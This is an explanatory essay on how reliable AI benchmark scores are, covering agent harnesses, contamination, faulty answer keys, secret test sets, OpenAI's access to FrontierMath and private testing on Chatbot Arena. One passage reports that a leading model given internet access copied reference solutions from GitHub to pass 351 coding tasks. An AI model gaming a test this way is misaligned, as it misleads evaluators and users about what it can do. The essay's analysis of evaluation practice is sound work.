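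An agent may take dozens of steps on a task, and at each step its harness determines what the model sees and what happens after an error. Zhang and colleagues measured the harness's effect by running three models in three harnesses on 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice for each combination. Every run was limited to 50 steps and 120 seconds per step.

The minimal harness gave the model no help with a long history or a failed tool call. The improved one compressed the history and retried failed calls. The full version added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The average scores were:

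| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching harnesses changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within one harness changed the score by 2.5 to 5 points. Each of the three models came first in one of the harnesses. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models.

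That ratio depends heavily on the study's design. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which kept the differences between models small, and their minimal harness lacked features that a working product would probably have. Some of the changes in rank also reflect tiny differences in score. In the improved harness, Kimi leads GPT-5.4 by one success in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the ratio holds elsewhere.

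Dan and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in October 2026. They ran three open-weight models in three existing agent harnesses (mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode) on all 642 tasks of their repaired benchmark. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Model choice accounted for about nine times as much of the variance in success as harness choice. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

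The two studies are compatible. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could not have raised their scores much. Inkling was clearly weaker, and including it increased the variance between models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise finds that how much the harness matters depends on the benchmark. It recommends using several harnesses when the aim is to compare the models themselves.

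In a small experiment, chance variation can easily look like a harness effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on 15 customer-service tasks, changing one setting, the agent's strategy, took GPT-4o from 10 successes to 6. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 11 successes to 13 when the researchers reran it without changing anything.

### What a description, code and transcripts reveal

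A written description lets a reader notice a missing setting or an unfair comparison, such as one between a vote over several answers and a single answer. It can't show whether the code did what was described. Sometimes the reader learns only that something was withheld. In a 2023 forum thread, *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one participant pointed out that the LLaMA paper mentioned custom prompts without disclosing them.

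Descriptions of agent tests are especially thin. Reuel and colleagues found, while compiling their "Evaluation Cards", that most published results omit basic settings. Every agent benchmark result they examined also lacked an evaluation plan and the limits on a run. They checked how much of a fuller, 28-field description, covering matters such as purpose and scoring rules, was available for each benchmark, and the median was 10.7%. Agent benchmarks also had the highest share of results reported only by the developer, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

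Runnable code lets users find faults in the evaluation procedure itself. In another thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user identified the exact version of the harness behind the Open LLM Leaderboard and reported a fault in how it split text into tokens. A later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average. A statement that the leaderboard used MMLU with five examples would not have revealed the fault.

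Code can also show that answers have leaked into a test. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, examined nine benchmark set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many agents on shared infrastructure. In four set-ups, three of them current versions and one older, they confirmed that test material had entered places such as the prompts, the worked examples or the grader's inputs. One of the four was an airline customer-service test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* appears to mention the same leak, in which the agent's worked examples overlapped with the test's tasks. Such leaks may make scores too high, but Yang and colleagues did not measure by how much.

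Even with the code, a reader may not know how a published number was produced. ykoreeda (2023), in *MMLU reproducibility issue*, ran the command that the Open LLM Leaderboard had published and could not reproduce the leaderboard's overall MMLU score by averaging the subject scores. The maintainers explained that they had processed the results further with their own code.

Transcripts record what happened in the run that produced the score. When Dan and colleagues allowed agents to use the internet, they found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The code would have shown that the agents had internet access, but a reader needs the transcripts to see how they used it. Dan and colleagues have published all 5,778 transcripts from the comparison of harnesses.

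An outsider who has a model's saved answers can also apply a different grader without running the model again, even after its developer has retired it. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) makes this possible for MMLU by publishing every prompt and prediction. The outsider also needs the test items to dispute a particular mark or the reference answer behind it.

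Yang and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out a problem in four of their nine set-ups, partly because transcripts were missing. The evidence they did have was also hard to interpret. Before discussing their differences, the two reviewers agreed on only four of the nine judgments about whether an incident had occurred. In a separate experiment, the team built an automatic scorer to detect whether models were reproducing known solutions, but it caught only one of the five clear cases that human reviewers found in a sample of the answers. The team therefore drew no conclusion about how often models reproduced solutions.

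### Why developers keep harnesses private

Zhang and colleagues think companies have strong competitive reasons to make their harnesses different from everyone else's. A harness may add several points to a model's score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares companies' own coding scores with the best results from open-source harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% by its developer's figures and 77.6% in the open harness OpenHands, and Gemini 3 Pro's scores were 76.2% and 74.2%. The survey attributes such gaps to choices in the harness, including the prompts and the method of selecting among candidate solutions. This is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it without seeing the companies' harnesses.

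A developer can fairly argue that customers buy the model and harness together, so their joint score is the one that matters. Zhang and colleagues accept this for someone choosing a product, but object when readers use the same score to rank models. They propose a "harness card" that describes the tools, the limits, the handling of long histories, the checks and the rules for retrying, but need not include the code. The developer could also publish the grader and its settings while keeping private the software that helps the agent work, since only that software is part of the product.

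Another option is to report a second score from a public harness. Developers may worry that this will make their models look worse, and Lambert agrees that it can, because developers train frontier models in their own harnesses. Publishing both scores would at least show the size of the difference.

Supporting outsiders also takes time. *Building on evaluation quicksand*, a late 2024 essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls it "understandable" that companies hide the details behind their scores. It notes that companies tune their evaluation code to internal needs, especially comparing training runs, and that standardising it for other people slows a team down. It also credits OpenAI with publishing some of its prompts and Meta with documenting how to reproduce its results using a public tool, so at least some of this work is evidently manageable.

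A company can also publish code without promising to maintain it. xAI has released the code of its coding agent, Grok Build, and Willison found the main prompts and the tools in it. The release was a single upload of about 840,000 lines with no development history. An outsider using this code to check a benchmark score would still need to know which version and settings xAI used for the test.

Disclosure is harder when a developer tests a model with unreleased internal software, which it may be unable to share or which may reveal a coming product. The developer can still disclose that the model had, say, a search tool and a two-hour limit, and release the rest when the product comes out. Readers could interpret the score immediately but would have to wait to reproduce it.

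Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure may not stop a company from trying many harnesses and reporting only its model's highest score. Requiring everyone to use the same harness would prevent this, but it could favour models that suit that harness and would slow the development of better harnesses.

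## Test items: reasons to keep them secret and reasons to publish them

A developer that publishes its harness and settings still has to decide whether to publish the 200 chemistry problems. Publishing them lets other chemists find mistakes in the answer key that would probably go unnoticed if the problems were secret. But it also makes later models more likely to have seen the problems in training.

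### Memorised answers and wrong answer keys

Suppose a rival's model can solve half of the problems it has never seen. Its training data included 60 of the 200 problems with their answers, and it has memorised them. It gets those 60 right, along with half of the other 140, for a total of 130, or 65%. It now appears to be better than the model that scored 62% without such help. In general,

S = m + (1 − m)p

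where m is the share of the test that the model has memorised and p is the share of unseen problems it can solve.

Contamination adds m(1 − p) to a model's score, where m is the share of the test it has memorised and p is the share it can solve without memorisation, so weak models gain the most. Memorising 30% of the test raises the score of a model that can solve half of the problems from 50% to 65%, but adds only three points for a model that can solve 90%. A reader who sees the 65% can't work back to the 50% without knowing m, which depends on training data that developers often withhold.

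Errors in the answer key can make a model look worse than it is. If 20 of the 200 reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores only 90%, because the grader rejects 20 of its answers. When the problems are secret, outsiders see only that the model failed one in ten, and they can't tell whether the model or the key was at fault.

The two problems can also hide each other. A model that has memorised the key, including its mistakes, can score above 90% on this test. Without having seen the key, a model could match the wrong answers only by luck or by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote them.

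### Evidence that secrecy helps

An early sign of contamination came in 2023, when GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

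A broader 2026 comparison estimated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model reached each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. About 110 such gaps, smoothed over time, put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

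This is what one would expect if the developers of open-weight models had trained on more of the public test items, whether on purpose or because they had not filtered them out. But there are other possible explanations:

- Many of the public scores came from developers testing their own models. A single independent tester ran most of the private benchmarks. Developers who choose favourable settings can narrow the gap on public tests without having trained on any of the items.
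- The benchmarks test different abilities. The gap was largest on reasoning, and all three reasoning benchmarks were private.
- Some testers avoid sending private questions to Chinese developers by running their models through other hosting companies. A faulty set-up at the host can lower the scores.
- Some of the private tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, for instance, and this kind of exposure would favour closed models.

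The data points are also not all independent, because one model release can supply several. Some contamination of the public scores still seems likely, but the comparison can't show how much of the four-month difference is due to contamination. It would also miss any contamination that helped open-weight and closed models equally.

### Secret tests also stop being useful

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close to each other, and to the highest score anyone has reached, that it can no longer rank them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They took the scores of the five best models on each and computed

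R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE  and  I = exp(−R²)

where s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index I is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the expected noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The standard error was 3.4 points, so R was 0.30 and I was 0.92.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. Akhtar and colleagues expected private benchmarks to saturate less than public ones, but found no statistically meaningful difference. They conclude that benchmark creators should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful.

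The evidence for this is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 7% to 93%, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit from secrecy. It also compared how saturated the benchmarks were at one point in time, not how fast they became saturated.

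The index also depends heavily on the formula for the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of items rather than the number itself, so MATH-500 counts as having about 22 problems. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the index about 0.14, which they would class as low. When they tested the index using the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks stayed largely the same, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

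A benchmark's age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Large tests were less saturated, though this follows partly from the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error. The trend with age was modest and not statistically significant. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

Saturation and contamination are different problems. If every leading model learns enough chemistry to solve all 200 problems, the test is saturated even if none of them has seen it before. Secrecy will have kept contamination from inflating the scores, but the developer will still need a harder test.

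### What outsiders found in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model must fix a reported fault, and tests that it can't see then check the fix. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the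 description had left out. For example, one description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a fix for three.

OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks are 16% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the maximum score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked nearly impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a later version of the software.

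To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and solution when given only the task's ID number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI gives examples but doesn't estimate how much of the test each model had memorised, so readers still can't correct the scores.

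Keeping the list of tasks secret would not have prevented all of this, because the bugs and their fixes were already public on GitHub. A secret test needs material that was never public. OpenAI now recommends tasks that experts write privately and, until more of these exist, the public part of SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's checks found less contamination in that part, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. Dan and colleagues have since had to repair the benchmark.

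OpenAI could have run the same audit on a secret test of its own. Publication lets other people check the findings and act on them. Anyone can look up the task with the unmentioned function name and see whether OpenAI is right. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and says it runs only the 484 tasks it could validate on its own systems.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

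Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions and a private set for detecting overfitting. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which expert reviewers then narrowed down.

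Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, and that the models can solve 80% of the other 950. This filter removes 760 good questions and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 bad ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of bad questions rises from 5% to about 21%, and reviewers have to find them.

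The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports a review by FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature. Using human reviewers and AI, FutureHouse judged about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers to be wrong or misleading according to published research. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check fully whether the answer was right. Scale AI later did its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

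These figures may not hold for other subjects. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the test, while mathematics makes up 41%. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,500 public questions, confirming 668 without changes, revising 1,143 and marking the remaining 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions corrected the explanation or the wording rather than the answer.

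Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected version. On questions where the original problem or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. This suggests that errors in the test had made the models look considerably less able than they were. However, AI models helped to check the answers and propose corrections, which may have moved the answer key towards answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. All the researchers work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and so has an interest in their scores on such tests.

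Outsiders could find these errors because they had the questions and answers, but they can't check the private set this way. The private questions probably contain similar errors if they went through the same selection and review.

### How an API exposes secret questions

Truong and colleagues argue that AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT, the American university admissions test, because a secret question sent through an API reaches the model's developer. A student who sits the SAT may remember a few questions, but a developer can record every question exactly and use it to train the next model. The tester can withhold the reference answers, but the developer could pay experts to work them out.

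A held-out test is therefore most secret the first time it is run on a developer's models. If the tester runs the 200 chemistry problems on one model in January and on its successor in June, the developer will have had the problems for five months. Scale AI, whose SEAL leaderboards use private questions, tries to deal with this by excluding models that may have been exposed to the questions through an API.

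Testers can also ask the provider not to keep their inputs, but they have to trust it to comply unless they use something like a secure enclave. If the provider insists on keeping inputs, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, a tester may have to leave the model out of the evaluation. Testers can run downloaded weights privately, so releasing a model's weights can make it easier to keep a test secret.

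### Separating the questions from the design

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. Content includes the questions, the reference answers and the rules for marking and combining the results. Design is an account of what the test is meant to measure and evidence that it does. They map five tests by how public their content and design are.

| Test | Content | Design |
|---|---|---|
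| HELM (Stanford) | Public, including model outputs | Public, with detailed documentation |
| SAT | Secret while in use | Public specifications and validity studies |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test (US standards institute NIST) | Secret, often even after testing | Published protocols, with less detail on specific tasks |
| SEAL (Scale AI) | Secret | Broad categories public, details mostly hidden |
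| Chatbot Arena | New questions from users | Largely public |

Their ideal is a test with private content and a public design, and of the five tests the SAT seems closest to it. The College Board, which runs the SAT, publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades, and outside specialists review the test.

Part of the case for secrecy comes from economics. Truong and colleagues cite a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which people spread their effort across all parts of their work because they don't know how much each part will count towards a reward. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know which areas of chemistry a test covers has more reason to improve its model in all of them. The economic result depends on assumptions about what people know and how much they dislike risk, and other economic models support openness.

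A weakness of the proposal is that it treats marking rules as content to be kept secret, although the paper elsewhere recommends making scoring criteria public. The chemistry developer could publish its rule for comparing units without revealing any questions, and readers could then see whether "500 mM" and "0.5 M" count as the same answer. Secrecy also makes conflicts of interest harder to detect. Scale AI sells training data to model developers and also tests their models, so the data it sells could resemble its own tests.

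### Four compromises

A developer can publish some of the questions and hold back the rest, as the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did. Comparing the two scores then gives an estimate of contamination. If the sets are equally hard and the model has not seen the held-out one,

m = (S_public − S_held-out) / (1 − S_held-out)

A model that scores 65% on the public questions and 50% on the held-out ones has memorised about 30% of the public set. But with 200 questions in each set, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 10 points. The comparison would probably miss a model that had memorised 10% of the public set, because memorising that many adds only five points to the score.

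Outsiders can also use the public questions to roughly estimate the quality of the rest. If the developer publishes 40 problems chosen at random and chemists find four wrong answers, the error rate in the whole set is probably between about 3% and 24%. If the developer picks the 40 itself, it may choose the ones it has checked most carefully, and outsiders can then infer little about the others.

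Another option is to publish the questions once the test is no longer in use. Contamination then matters much less, and outsiders can check the old scores, though they would also need the transcripts because the developer may have retired the models by then. The main drawback is the delay. If a faulty answer key made a model look safe enough to release, outsiders would not find out until long afterwards. Some testers may also want to reuse their data, and NIST often keeps its test sets secret even after an evaluation. Akhtar and colleagues recommend setting rules in advance for when to revise or retire a benchmark, and those rules could include a publication date.

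Testers can also write new questions regularly and publish the old ones. A model can't have memorised a problem that didn't exist when its training ended. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add new questions to limit contamination, but they still had saturation indices of 0.99 and 0.77. The leading models all scored about 79% on LiveBench, so it no longer separated them well, even though they hadn't solved it. New questions are expensive, and testers have less time to check them. They may also be harder or easier than the old ones, which makes it difficult to compare a model tested in January with one tested in June.

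Finally, a developer can let outside experts inspect the secret questions and report what they find. This could reveal errors in the answer key without letting the key into training data, and it suits questions too hazardous to publish. Inspections like this take a lot of work. OpenAI's audit of 138 coding tasks took at least 828 individual reviews, and Zhai and colleagues had two independent teams propose corrections before a third group decided between them.

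Readers would have to trust the auditors, who can make mistakes. Three engineers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and OpenAI still found 82 flawed ones later. By then its reviewers knew where to look because they had the results of many model runs. Auditors of a secret test would therefore need transcripts of model runs as well as the questions. They could also publish a few of the faulty items, which the developer would have to replace anyway, so that readers could judge the audit.

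## Unequal access to a test: FrontierMath and Chatbot Arena

A secret test can still compare companies fairly if none of them has seen the questions. That condition fails if one company pays for the 200 chemistry problems and gets 160 of them with their answers, while its rivals and the public get none.

This unequal access adds to the problems of secrecy because outsiders can't assume that two companies' scores are comparable. The company with the 160 problems could train its model on them. Even if it never does, it can test every version of its model on them during development and keep the changes that raise the score, while its rivals get a single score after their models are finished.

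Two disputes in 2025 concerned unequal access to a test. OpenAI turned out to own most of FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which it had just announced a record. A few months later, researchers accused the operators of Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, of giving a few large companies more attempts and more data than everyone else.

### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. The mathematicians who wrote them signed non-disclosure agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. Many people took this to mean that no AI company would see the questions. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3 and its FrontierMath score, and Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum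 LessWrong, complained that many contributors had not known about the funding.

In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* described Epoch's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions apart from a planned held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only around the time of the o3 launch. Epoch could tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but not which one. It told only some of them, which it later called a mistake.

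The held-out set caused further confusion. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch first wrote as if it already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said his team was still developing it, so nobody could have used it to check the score that OpenAI announced in December. Epoch later said that the set would have 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that this was not a proper hold-out and wanted o3 tested on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. His objection was reasonable because OpenAI could pay specialists to solve the problems.

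Besiroglu said that Epoch had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. An OpenAI researcher gave a more detailed assurance, quoted in a timeline compiled by the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce. According to the researcher, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing which version of o3 to announce. If that is right, access to the problems did not affect the December score.

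Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept a promise not to train on the FrontierMath problems, so one contributing mathematician doubted that even a written promise would help. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could keep such a promise and still use the problems to compare small experimental models, which could speed up its research considerably. Glazer believed o3's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model itself.

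Good problems are expensive, and Epoch says it approached several possible funders before OpenAI. One commenter estimated the cost of FrontierMath at between $400,000 and $2 million, based partly on Epoch's job advertisements. Few organisations other than AI developers have that much to spend on a mathematics test. But sponsorship doesn't have to include exclusive access to the answers, and Epoch could have disclosed both the sponsorship and the access from the start if it had negotiated the right to.

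### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

When OpenAI announced o3, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the model could score over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing for each answer. No other model had scored more than 2%, according to BusinessGhana. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch published its own result of about 10%.

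The gap of about 15 points is too large to be chance, since the standard error of the difference is just under four points with these sample sizes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible causes, and the change of model is a fourth.

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An early version of o3 | The released o3 |
| Computing per problem | Very high, amount not given | What the released model allowed, within Epoch's token limit |
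| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch's own |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |

The change in problems probably explains only a small part. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set contained the same 180 problems and the early o3 could solve 15% of the 110 new ones, it would have scored 21% on all 290. Even if it had failed every new problem, it would have scored 15.5%. (Epoch also moved ten problems into a public sample. If the early o3 had solved all ten, that minimum would be 12%.)

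Computing probably explains more of the gap. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which roughly matched Epoch's. If OpenAI got both scores from the same model, harness and problems, extra computing explains most of the difference. That computing could include extra attempts, but OpenAI did not explain how it got the higher score. Epoch's token limit may also have held o3 back. Epoch raised the limit tenfold in November 2025, to a million tokens per problem, because models kept running out, so it must have been about 100,000 when Epoch tested o3.

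ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that the released o3 was a different model from the early version, adapted for chat and other products, and could not use as much computing. On a different test, the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning puzzles, the early version scored 75.7% at the lower of two computing levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that it scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The released o3 scored 53% at its medium setting.

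So extra computing added about 12 points on those puzzles, and the other changes together lowered the score by at least 20. These proportions may not hold for FrontierMath. OpenAI had trained the early version on many of the public ARC puzzles, but says it did not train the released version on them directly.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the harness contributed, because OpenAI did not publish it. The best estimate is that compute accounts for the largest share of the 15 points and the new problems for a few at most. The change of model and the harness account for an unknown remainder.

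The drop is poor evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. OpenAI owned the problems in both tests, so memorised answers would probably have raised both scores. To find how much each difference between the tests contributed to the gap, someone would have to change one at a time, starting by running the early model in Epoch's harness on the 290 problems. Epoch could have done this through an API, but OpenAI never released that model.

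### Who can see FrontierMath in 2026

OpenAI still has more access than anyone else except Epoch. FrontierMath now has a main set (Tiers 1–3) and a smaller set of research-level problems (Tier 4). According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the main set and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it could see 28 of the 48 private problems, with their solutions. The other 20 are hidden from it and form the kind of hold-out set that Romer had asked for.

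Epoch AI has used the held-out problems to check whether OpenAI's models do better on problems whose solutions OpenAI can see. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the results for GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Model and set | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

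In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points lower on the held-out problems. Epoch notes that the difference is not statistically significant. The margin of error is about 15 points, so the result is compatible with no advantage, but also with one of 20 points.

In Tier 4 both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, and Epoch concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting" for GPT-5.2 Pro. But the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage on the others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that five of the eight problems solved by the earlier GPT-5 Pro were held out, although held-out problems make up less than half of the set. Epoch could check whether they are easier by publishing the same split for Google's or Anthropic's models, since neither company has had access to either part. If those models also score 30 points higher on the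 held-out problems, the difference comes from the problems.

Restricted access also limited who could correct the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a second version, released in June 2026 after Epoch found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Before then, OpenAI could have looked up the answers to most of the problems if it suspected an error, but its rivals could not have. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the new version.

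Epoch AI's newer collection avoids some of this. *About FrontierMath* describes a set of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to see. A computer checks proposed solutions, so the method only works for problems whose solutions a program can verify.

### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which started at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, lets visitors ask any question instead of using a fixed list. Two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Willison (2025) observes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were by then using the scores to judge investments worth billions of dollars.

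The Arena calculates the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength πᵢ and sets the chance that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The published score is a logarithm of this strength, on a scale like the one used in chess. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes against its rival, and a model with an 11-point lead should win just under 52%.

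*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It also used a sample of contests collected between January and March 2025 to identify anonymous models that companies were testing before release. It found 27 from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. Smaller companies had far fewer, and academic labs had none. A company could test many variants and publish only the score of the one it released.

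Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena, and they disclose this. They began the study after noticing that the Arena was showing one of those models less often than its commercial rivals.

The Arena score in Meta's Llama 4 announcement came from an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, not the version whose weights Meta released. People who downloaded Maverick could test it as much as they liked, but they did not have the model that received the score. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public.

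### How much the best of 27 gains

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, because only a limited number of people vote. Each error has about a 97.4% chance of being below 1.95 standard errors, so the chance that all 27 are below that is 0.974²⁷, or about one half. The best score is therefore too high by at least 1.95 standard errors about half the time, and by about 2.0 standard errors on average. If a company tests only one variant, its score is not inflated on average.

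After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about six points, which makes the inflation about 13 points. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the Arena's operator LMArena, gives a similar estimate of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the inflation disappears as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues suggest much larger effects, but their figures are inconsistent. They say in one passage that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Both figures come from a simulation. LMArena correctly objects that the result depends on how far apart the researchers assumed the variants' scores would be. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires the scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from ten requires about 65.

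The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from such errors.

Real variants also differ in quality. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, though the margins of error were again wide. If the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is six, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6²), or about 21. The top scorer is then on average 42 points above the company's typical variant. About 38 of these points reflect a real difference in quality and would remain after any number of new votes, while the other three or four are luck.

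LMArena regards the real part as a benefit, because the Arena has helped a company find the model that people prefer. Singh and colleagues see an unfair advantage, because a rival with equally good variants but only one attempt would rank lower. Both descriptions are accurate. Whether the advantage matters depends on whether the score is meant to rank the released products or the companies' general ability to build models. The chosen variant is also the one that best suits the Arena's visitors, whose preferences may differ from those of other users.

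### Who receives the visitors' prompts

A company that serves its own model sees every prompt the Arena sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated each group's share of these prompts from the number of contests its models took part in.

| Recipient | Share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| All closed models | 61.4% |
| OpenAI alone | 20.4% |
| Google alone | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
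| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Part of the imbalance comes from the number of models in each group. If the remaining 119 of the 243 models were all closed, each received an average of about 0.52% of the data, against 0.36% for each open-weight model. Differences between companies were larger. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. The Arena had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of closed ones.

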